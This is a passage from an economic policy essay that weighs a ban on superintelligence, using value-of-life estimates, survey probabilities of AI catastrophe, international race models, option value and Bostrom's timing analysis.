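The link between growth and interest rates is also looser than the formula suggests. If AI enriched a few owners and cut wages, most workers would want to save more, which would hold rates down. Fear of a severe but survivable disaster has the same effect and is the reason for the reviewers' −0.5%. Rates can also fall for reasons unrelated to growth, as when central banks' bond purchases kept British yields well below the Green Book rate for years. Freeman and Groom nevertheless treat a persistent gap between yields and the Green Book rate as a sign that the growth forecast may need revising.

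*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examines American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. The simple version of the theory predicts that yields would have risen if investors had seen each release as a step toward explosive growth or extinction.

Even if investors are well informed, their bond prices cannot show whether the chance of a boom is 5% or 1%. That difference matters most for a ban, and it changed the expected loss of output from the 20-year ban almost fourfold. If 30-year bonds would yield 2% when nobody expected a boom, a 50% chance of 10% growth would raise the yield by about 2.2 percentage points, a 20% chance by 0.7 points, and a 5% chance by less than 0.2 points. That last effect is smaller than the gap between the yields on 20-year and 40-year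 British bonds. The low yields are therefore good evidence only that most investors do not think a boom is likely.

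## Counting a small chance of catastrophe

The main benefit of a superintelligence ban is a lower chance that AI kills a great many people. Agencies already put a dollar value on lower risks of death when they regulate cars and factories. The simplest way to assess a ban is to do the same calculation for the whole population at once.

### The direct method

The analyst multiplies four numbers:

benefit = p × q × N × VSL.

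Here p is the probability of the catastrophe without a ban, q is the share of p that the ban removes, and N is the number of people with standing whom the catastrophe would kill. Federal agencies generally use a VSL of $10 million, according to Gilson's (2026) interview with Charles Jones for Stanford's business school.

If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a ban would cut that chance by a fifth, the ban would lower each American's risk of death by one percentage point. Across 340 million people, that is 3.4 million expected deaths avoided. At $10 million per statistical life, the benefit is $34 trillion, slightly more than the United States produces in a year. If the deaths would come in year 10 and the value of a statistical life stays constant, the present value is $25 trillion at a 3% discount rate and $17 trillion at 7%.

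The choice of VSL matters less than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Across that range, one percentage point of risk is worth between $24 trillion and $56 trillion. British transport officials value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, so the same point for 69 million residents comes to about £1.4 trillion, or half a year's output. The danger is the same in both countries, but the British figure is smaller relative to the economy because the British government places a lower value on preventing a death.

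Herzog (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, applies the VSL to "normal" AI risks, which stop short of extinction. He puts their probability at 0.002% to 0.006% over a century and their worldwide cost at $1.44 trillion to $4.32 trillion. He thinks extinction risks call for either prohibition or no regulation. But his equations assume that each unit of protection reduces the danger by the same amount, however much protection a society already has, and this assumption leads to an all-or-nothing answer.

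### How much Jones would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes instead that protection has diminishing returns. He starts with a comparison to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3% and led the United States to give up about 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He concedes that the analogy is loose and that 4% may not have been the right amount.

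In his model, an average person gives up part of each year's income for safety during a dangerous period of ten years. At the end of it comes a single risk of extinction. If total spending over the period equals z years of GDP, the remaining risk is

p × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^z],

where φ is the part of the risk that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that part that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets p at 1% and both φ and ξ at 0.5. He takes μ as 2, discounts at 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. A VSL of $10 million makes a life worth about 180 years of average consumption. The society should keep spending until the last dollar of lost consumption hurts as much as the risk it removes.

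| Case | Yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

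The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or $88,000 at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. It lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million, so the spending isn't worth its cost. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula compares the value of a whole remaining life with one year's sacrifice, but people make that sacrifice every year for ten years.

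Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The ten-year results therefore hold for risks ten times as large, so a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the right amount falls to zero, and it stays there until the risk reaches about 2.4%. His main conclusion, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even for people who care only about themselves, then holds only if the risk is higher than he assumed or the money is spent more effectively. If one future generation also counts, the right amount at a 1% risk is about 5% of GDP.

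### The case without the far future

Some advocates of AI safety argue that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter.

"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. With a world population of just under 9 billion, each American on these estimates has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

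The two authors then list measures such as better laboratory safety, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, and discounting over ten years at 7% reduces this to $646 billion. People alive today would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their interests count.

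These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut in risk of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that cut, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit rises to $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. The weakest input is the size of the cut, which they defend only as a low bar that seems plausible to them.

Their figures support cheap precautions much more clearly than a ban. Most of the money in the package goes to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. A ban that cut the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would also be worth $646 billion, or about 2% of one year's American output. To pass a cost-benefit test, a ban would have to cut the risk by much more than that or forgo very little growth.

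Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments should not treat the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. A government that did would impose extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they think the public would vote it out. One burden they mention is very cautious regulation of technology, which could deprive people of better goods and cures for diseases. By their standard, a democratic government could ban superintelligence if present citizens would pay the cost for their own safety and moral commitments.

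### Where the VSL stops working

Economists measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks, often around one in 10,000. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk is 100 times as large. Multiplying by the VSL assumes that people would pay 100 times as much for it, but at some point they run out of money. At $10 million per life, the total for all Americans is $3.4 quadrillion, more than a century of national output.

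The next table uses the utility function from the earlier sections to show where the multiplication fails. It lists the share of consumption someone would give up every year to remove an immediate risk of death, assuming μ is 1.25 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| Risk removed | Multiplying by the VSL | Using the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.8% |
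| 10% | 60% | 43% |
| 50% | 300% | 89% |

The direct method is accurate enough for a ban that removes one percentage point of risk. At ten points it overstates what people would pay by 40%, and at 50 points it implies they would pay three times what they consume.

The VSL also measures only what living people will pay for their own safety, so it leaves out everyone not yet born. Shulman and Thornley would add what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments, including commitments to future people. The Justice Department set some precedent for this when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings and considered what other people would pay to make the buildings accessible to wheelchair users. If Americans would each give $5 a year for humanity's long-term survival, an agency could count $1.65 billion a year. That sum would be significant for building shelters but would hardly change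 the assessment of a ban.

Most American VSL estimates also come from wages for dangerous jobs. A roofer who accepts higher pay for a higher risk of falling expects his children to outlive him and benefit from the money. Nobody has measured how much he would want for a risk that would kill them too. He would probably want more, so the VSL may undervalue preventing extinction even if only people alive today are counted.

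### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Using the value of a statistical life (VSL) gives a catastrophe a finite price. But in 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued, in work on climate change, that the expected loss from a catastrophe might have no upper limit. His result, which he called the dismal theorem, depends on how quickly the probability of a catastrophe falls, compared with how quickly the loss grows, as catastrophes become more severe.

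At μ = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much whenever consumption halves. Worse outcomes are also less likely, and everything depends on how quickly their probability falls. With a thin tail, it falls fast enough to outweigh the rising value of a dollar. With a fat tail, it does not. These invented probabilities show the difference:

| Consumption falls to | Worth of an extra dollar | Thin tail: probability | Worth × probability | Fat tail: probability | Worth × probability |
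|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1% | 0.04 | 1% | 0.04 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.5% | 0.08 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 0.01% | 0.0064 | 0.25% | 0.16 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 0.001% | 0.0026 | 0.125% | 0.32 |

If the rows continue forever, the thin-tail products add up to about 0.07, while the fat-tail products keep doubling, so their sum has no limit. A society facing the fat tail should give up almost anything today for one more dollar in the worst outcomes.

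Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to avoid. Even if outcomes follow a thin-tailed bell curve, people must estimate its width from limited data, and allowing for the chance that it is much wider than estimated makes the tails fat. There are no past cases of superintelligence to estimate from, so the argument seems to apply fully.

William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost everything they own to avoid the faintest chance of ruin. Societies do not behave that way toward asteroids, for example. Robert Pindyck of MIT made the related point that once an economist caps the value of an extra dollar, a thin tail with a high chance of moderate losses can justify more spending than a fat one.

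Weitzman knew that some cap was necessary and suggested basing it on something like the VSL, but he warned that the answer would then depend heavily on the cap. If only living Americans count, the direct method already caps the loss from extinction at $3.4 quadrillion, so the analyst needs the probability of extinction rather than the shape of a tail. The theorem is more relevant to disasters that leave survivors in desperate poverty. It does not clearly favor a ban even in those cases, because a superintelligence might prevent some other disaster, such as a pandemic. If the expected loss were unlimited both with and without a ban, the analyst could not subtract one from the other.

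### Several catastrophes at once

In a 2015 article, Ian Martin and Pindyck showed that a government cannot assess policies against major catastrophes one at a time. Even if each policy would pass a cost-benefit test alone, adopting all of them may be a mistake, because paying for one leaves people less able to afford the next.

Suppose that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that removing any one of these risks costs 35% of today's consumption every year. People would pay 43% to remove a 10% risk, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but all three together would cost 105% of consumption, which is impossible. Under the same utility function, one project raises expected welfare by about 3% compared with doing nothing, while two projects lower it by about 5%. The difference between evaluating projects separately and together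 is negligible when they are small, but a superintelligence ban might cost a large part of future income.

Policies can also overlap in the risks they reduce. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen with a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either policy alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter point. A ban on AI that might help terrorists start a pandemic would prevent less harm if the government had already paid for good pandemic defenses.

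### How likely the catastrophe is

The probability p has the widest range of any input. In the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions among 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly forecasters with good records on short-term questions, put it at 0.12%.

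| Estimate | Probability | Expected loss to Americans if it meant certain death |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptical forecasters | 0.12% | $4 trillion |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | $170 trillion |
| AI researchers, mean | 16.2% | $551 trillion |
| Concerned experts | 20% | $680 trillion |

The disagreement is mainly about AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in an earlier tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, and the median skilled forecaster put it at 1%. That is a sixfold gap, while the two groups in the AI project differed by a factor of more than 160.

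Some individual researchers give even higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI estimates 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. People who state such estimates in public are not a random sample, and nor are audiences at events about AI risk. At one Harvard event, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before the speakers began.

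*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the survey question. The middle 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right, because the models share much of their training text, including text about the surveys.

The survey question also fits the direct method poorly. It has no end date, so part of the 5% may reflect dangers that arise long after a ten-year ban expires. It also covers disempowerment, which people might survive, whereas the VSL applies to deaths. Freitas Groff (2023) compared AI with broad classes of past events and found that AI taking control of human resources was considerably more likely than human extinction. An agency would do better with a question like the one in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*,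 which concerns AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population.

### Whether an agency may use such estimates

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 allows agencies to ask experts for probabilities when data are missing. It also tells them to present a formal analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. For its 2006 standards on fine particles, the EPA asked 12 specialists how strongly the particles raise death rates. Those specialists could draw on decades of health studies, but AI researchers have no comparable evidence. An agency could probably use the AI surveys lawfully if it published the whole range, but if a rule relied on the 20% estimate and ignored the 0.12% estimate, a court might well strike it down as arbitrary.

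*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that a probability needs a defined event, and that some of the ways AI could cause a disaster may not have occurred to anyone. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this. In 2024 a federal terrorism insurance program had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. Estimating the damage from a described bomb is much easier than estimating the chance that someone sets it off, but the proposed procedure would at least force experts to say what they think would happen, which a survey answer of 5% does not.

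### Tiny probabilities and large ones

A common objection is that this method can justify anything. A one-in-a-million chance of killing every American has an expected cost of $3.4 billion, so anyone could demand a costly rule by inventing a frightening enough story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward for a small payment and the victim pays because there is a tiny chance the promise is true.

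The usual reply is that the probabilities at issue are not tiny. Even the skeptics' 0.12%, about one in 830, is higher than the cancer risks for which the EPA sets cleanup standards, which range from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Freitas Groff concludes from past cases that the risk from AI is not a Pascal's mugging, though most of those cases do not support a chance of disaster above one half.

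That is a good answer to the objection that the numbers are small, but they could still be invented. Nobody has a record of successful forecasts about human extinction, and an invented 5% distorts an assessment more than an invented one in a million. The same objection applies to the growth estimate, where a 5% chance of 30% growth produced nearly all the expected cost of the 20-year ban. A department that rejects a 5% chance of extinction for lack of evidence should also reject a 5% chance of 30% growth.

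### What one country can remove

Even if everyone agreed on p, the benefit of a ban would still depend on q, the share of the risk it removes. When one country stops and others continue, q might be large, zero or negative.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom. With more competitors, each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or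 not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The same reasoning applies to countries. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect each racer's decision, because all of them suffer it equally. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make two countries prefer keeping a joint pause to breaking it, if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The two results are compatible, because a large enough danger can give countries reason to keep an agreement but gives each of them little reason to stop alone. The exception is when each developer adds a separate danger, so that stopping one makes everybody safer.

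Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also describe how one country could help by moving first. If a company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors feel less pressure and should slow down too. A law is more credible than a company's promise, and it would reduce the number of competitors. But if chips and engineers moved to the remaining companies, AI would arrive sooner. Whether it would also be more dangerous depends on how many companies are left, because if there are only a few, they can put the extra resources into safety. The model also favors a cautious government project in some circumstances, but a complete ban would rule out such a project.

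A rough example, again with invented numbers, shows how much the value of a ban depends on the reaction abroad. American laboratories have a 60% chance of building superintelligence first, with an 8% risk of extinction if they do. Foreign laboratories have a 40% chance, with a 13% risk because they take less care. The total risk is 10%. If a ban stops the American laboratories and the foreign ones change nothing, the risk rises to 13%, and the ban's benefit under the direct method is minus $102 trillion. If the foreign laboratories respond to the lower competitive pressure by cutting their own risk to 7%, the benefit is plus $102 trillion.

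Published scenarios vary just as widely. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the risk is 80% if two countries race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the risk falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% from a 12-month joint pause. The unilateral pause works because the leader is still ahead when it ends. If the pause were any longer, the follower would overtake the leader, so the result gives little support for a ten-year ban by one country. The 29% figure also depends on the danger ending when the first country succeeds. On that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a risk of 7%, but the risk is 79% if the second country's development remains dangerous in its own right.

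An assessor also has to compare the ban with milder rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports an example published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a government limit on each company's risk cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) starts from the same 75% and lowers it to 51% by moving computing power from customers to safety research, without delaying AI development. If such a rule were already in place, the assessor could credit a ban only with reducing the remaining risk.

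All these percentages come from scenarios based on judgment. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Without that measurement and a forecast of what foreign laboratories would do, a department could defend almost any value of q. If p is 5%, each tenth of the risk that the department credits the ban with removing adds $17 trillion to the benefits.

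## The value of waiting when a decision cannot be undone

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 160, and a government that decides today has to choose among them. A government that decides in five years may have better evidence, as long as nobody has built superintelligence in the meantime. Economists call the added value of keeping later choices open "option value". It counts in favor of a ban if superintelligence cannot be undone, but against a ban that would itself be irreversible.

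### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the idea in a 1974 article about whether a government should develop wild land that it could not later restore. They showed that an analyst who compares only the expected benefits and costs of developing today will approve too much development, because preserving the land lets the government decide again after it has learned more. In the same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that planners make too many irreversible decisions if they replace each uncertain quantity with its average.

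Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that can postpone building a factory holds something like a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy. Building the factory uses up the option, so the company should wait until the factory is worth at least its cost plus the value of the option.

Option value comes from the chance to learn something by waiting, so it exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, and it disappears if waiting would bring no new information. This makes it different from a dislike of risk, which may lead someone to refuse a gamble even if they will never learn anything more about it.

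### A two-period example

Suppose superintelligence is safe with a probability of 95% and would bring a gain worth 100. With a probability of 5% it is dangerous and would cause a loss of D. Building now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × D = 95 − 0.05D.

If the government waits five years, it finds out which case holds and builds only if the system is safe. At a 3% discount rate, a gain of 100 in five years is worth 86.3 today, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 86.3, or 81.9. Waiting gives up 13.1 by delaying the gain but avoids an expected loss of 0.05D, so it is the better choice if D exceeds about 261.

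An analyst who only asked whether building now passes a cost-benefit test would approve it at any D up to 1,900. At a D of 1,000, for example, building now passes with a value of 45, but waiting is worth 81.9. The difference of 36.9 is the option value. The example involves no risk aversion, since the calculation only adds up expected gains and losses.

Five years of study might not settle the question. Let q be the chance that the truth comes out during the delay. If it doesn't, the government faces the same choice again five years later. Waiting then wins if D exceeds

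1,900 × (1 − 0.863) / (1 − 0.863 × (1 − q)).

| Chance that the delay reveals the truth | Waiting wins if D exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 261 |
| 50% | 459 |
| 25% | 739 |
| 10% | 1,167 |
| 0% | 1,900 |

In the last row, waiting wins only when the government should not build at all.

The welfare figures used earlier suggest a realistic value for D. With μ at 1.25 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, the welfare loss from extinction is about 3.4 times the gain from a tenfold rise in consumption, so D is about 343. At Britain's 0.5% discount rate for welfare, waiting is the better choice if the delay has at least an 11% chance of revealing the truth.

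Waiting can also be worthwhile even if it provides no new information, as long as researchers use the time to make the system safer. In the original example, halving the 5% risk over five years would justify the delay once D exceeds about 383.

### What people can learn during a ban

How gradually a society should adopt a risky technology depends on how it learns about the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. A sector should adopt the technology only when

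yearly gain from adopting > π × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck),

where π is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly rate of arrival if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

Each year without a disaster lowers π, so more sectors should adopt the technology as time passes. In the numerical example, π starts at 20% and λ is 5%, so π falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after 20. Half of the sectors would be unable to reverse adoption, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

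In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness. The discount rate is also only 4%, so when the gains grow almost that fast, delaying them by a few years barely reduces their present value. When the damage is small compared with a sector's output, the result reverses and a better technology should spread faster.

The model cannot represent explosive growth, because growth above the 4% discount rate would make the total gain infinite. In the model, society also learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology, and this assumption favors a ban.

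*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using AI. The model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if harmful, damage of 5. The periods are five years apart, and the discount rate is 3%.

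If the government can learn nothing, it should adopt AI only when the chance of harm is below 20%. If it can learn from use and reverse course, it should adopt AI everywhere at once up to a 32% chance of harm. (The formula in Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error and would give 45%.) If adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning should make a government more cautious if it would otherwise adopt AI everywhere, and more willing to adopt if it would otherwise narrowly reject it. At a 15% chance of harm, it should start with about three quarters of the economy instead of all of it, and at 21%, with just under half instead of none.

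Gans is mainly concerned with harms that people survive, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Widespread use is a good way to find those harms but a poor way to find out whether a system would kill everyone. His argument therefore supports wide use of the narrower AI that a ban would leave legal, but it supports building superintelligence only if a dangerous system would first do some smaller, visible harm.

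Laboratory research could continue under a ban, and its value would depend on how the laboratories used their computers. In the scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety research normally uses 5% of a laboratory's computing power. If a pause shifts all the computers to serving customers, safety knowledge grows at half its normal speed. If it shifts them from capability research to safety research, knowledge grows at 2.16 times its normal speed. Over 12 months, the first kind of pause removes about 40% of the later danger and the second removes about 89%. A law that only prohibited training would allow either outcome.

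### Speed limits and deadlines

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study when speed limits on a technology are the best policy. A ban is a speed limit of zero. In their model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and a company can scale it up but cannot scale it back down. People learn about it both by scaling it up and by waiting. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harms or too much about its own gains.

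The regulator sets a cap for each period, equal to the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with the information it has, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The first theorem is that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however biased it is. A company stays below the cap only when it has learned, or expects to learn, something bad about the technology, and then its caution helps everyone. The second theorem is that the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

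The theorems include no numbers and leave out rival countries. They support caution under a rule that changes with the evidence, whereas a ten-year ban keeps the cap at zero regardless of new evidence. A permanent cap of zero would be right only if no possible discovery could justify raising it.

Gan asks how long the caution has to last. A regulator promises that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. In Gan's scenario, the final system without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, and the total is at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with the 12 months of permitted delay it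 can last at most 30 months.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At 69%, one policy can keep both. The laboratory does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay would lower the minimum productivity needed from 57% to about 12%. A long ban is therefore a kind of insurance against slow safety research, provided the laboratories do that research throughout and no rival catches up.

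### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the technology's dangers. In this paper he counts only the interests of people alive today, who will all eventually die without better medicine.

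He assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then lengthens the average remaining life unless the risk of extinction exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be about 33%.

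Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work saves more expected life than a year of ordinary deaths costs. Solving his model for the best date, the world should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. These are some of Bostrom's results without discounting:

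| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work makes moderate progress, since waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. At the 5% risk that the median AI researcher gives, no wait in the table exceeds eight months. A 3% discount rate lengthens some waits because distant centuries of life then count for less. For example, with a 50% starting risk and 1% progress, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

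The short waits depend heavily on the death rate. Spreading 40 remaining years evenly means 2.5% of people die each year. The actual rate is about 0.8% by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive are not yet old. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years at the 0.8% rate, or somewhat less after allowing for the aging of today's population. The best delay also rises to about 11 years if life expectancy after the launch is assumed to be 60 years instead of 1,400. With a 5% starting risk and the same 10% progress, launching at once remains best after either change.

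Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once the finished system exists and researchers can test it directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. He would often speed up development to reach this stage sooner, and summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On these assumptions, a superintelligence ban comes at the wrong time because it stops laboratories just before the most useful research begins. But Bostrom counts the danger only at launch, so he assumes that a finished superintelligence stays safely in the laboratory while people study it, which supporters of a ban doubt.

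Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favor of rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom, however, writes that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. One objection on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper was that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people also care about their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch, and that he meant to examine only one part of a more complicated ethical view.

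Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every past generation should have gambled everything on a faint hope of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. This is a good objection to using the model as a general rule, but a weaker one against the claim that superintelligence is different, because past generations had no plausible route to much longer lives.

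For a government, the most important choice is whose interests to count. Bostrom leaves out everyone not yet born, which excludes most of what extinction would destroy. In the earlier example that counted future people fully, a ten-year delay needed to reduce the risk by only 1.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### When a ban cannot be undone

A ban keeps the option to build open only if a later government can and will lift it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists several reasons this might not happen. Officials might procrastinate each time the launch date came around, like a swimmer reluctant to enter cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait another few decades. Bostrom considers a ban more likely to become permanent if it comes from a mass movement against AI, or if a worldwide treaty leaves nowhere for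 development to continue.

In the two-period example with a D of 1,000, waiting was worth 81.9 if it was certain to reveal the truth, compared with 45 for building now. In that case, a government should wait unless the chance that the ban becomes permanent exceeds 45%. If waiting has only a one-in-four chance of revealing the truth, that limit drops to 9%, so even a modest risk of a permanent ban can justify building now.

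Some losses are permanent even if the government lifts the ban on time. Engineers may have moved abroad or into other work. Chips and algorithms may have kept improving, so that development restarts with a sudden jump, which Bostrom thinks could be more dangerous than steady progress. People who might have lived will also have died. If superintelligence would have halved a death rate of 1% a year, an extra 0.5% of the population dies in each year of delay. If we count only people now alive and weigh every death equally, the ban would have to reduce extinction risk by half a percentage point a year to make up for those deaths. The required reduction would be smaller if we counted years of life lost instead, because most people who die in a given year are old.

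*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the losses from delay as "recoverable and finite" and those from a failed launch as unbounded. The losses from delay are finite, but they are not recoverable for people who die waiting for a cure.

Building can also be irreversible in less dramatic ways. Gans cites nuclear power, where military needs led engineers to settle on reactor designs that may not have been the safest or most efficient. The AI industry may likewise depend on one kind of system, with no developed alternative, by the time a harm appears. Gans would pay researchers to keep developing other designs, which a government could do with or without a ban.

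### When a rival can build first

Waiting has no option value if someone else can make the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two countries that can each deploy the same kind of system, and the winner takes the whole prize. In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the system has a 95% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each country 1,000.

| What the country or countries want | Deploy once the prize exceeds |
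|---|---|
| To avoid coming second | 10.5 |
| To expect a gain from deploying | 63.2 |
| The best result for both countries together | 115.8 |

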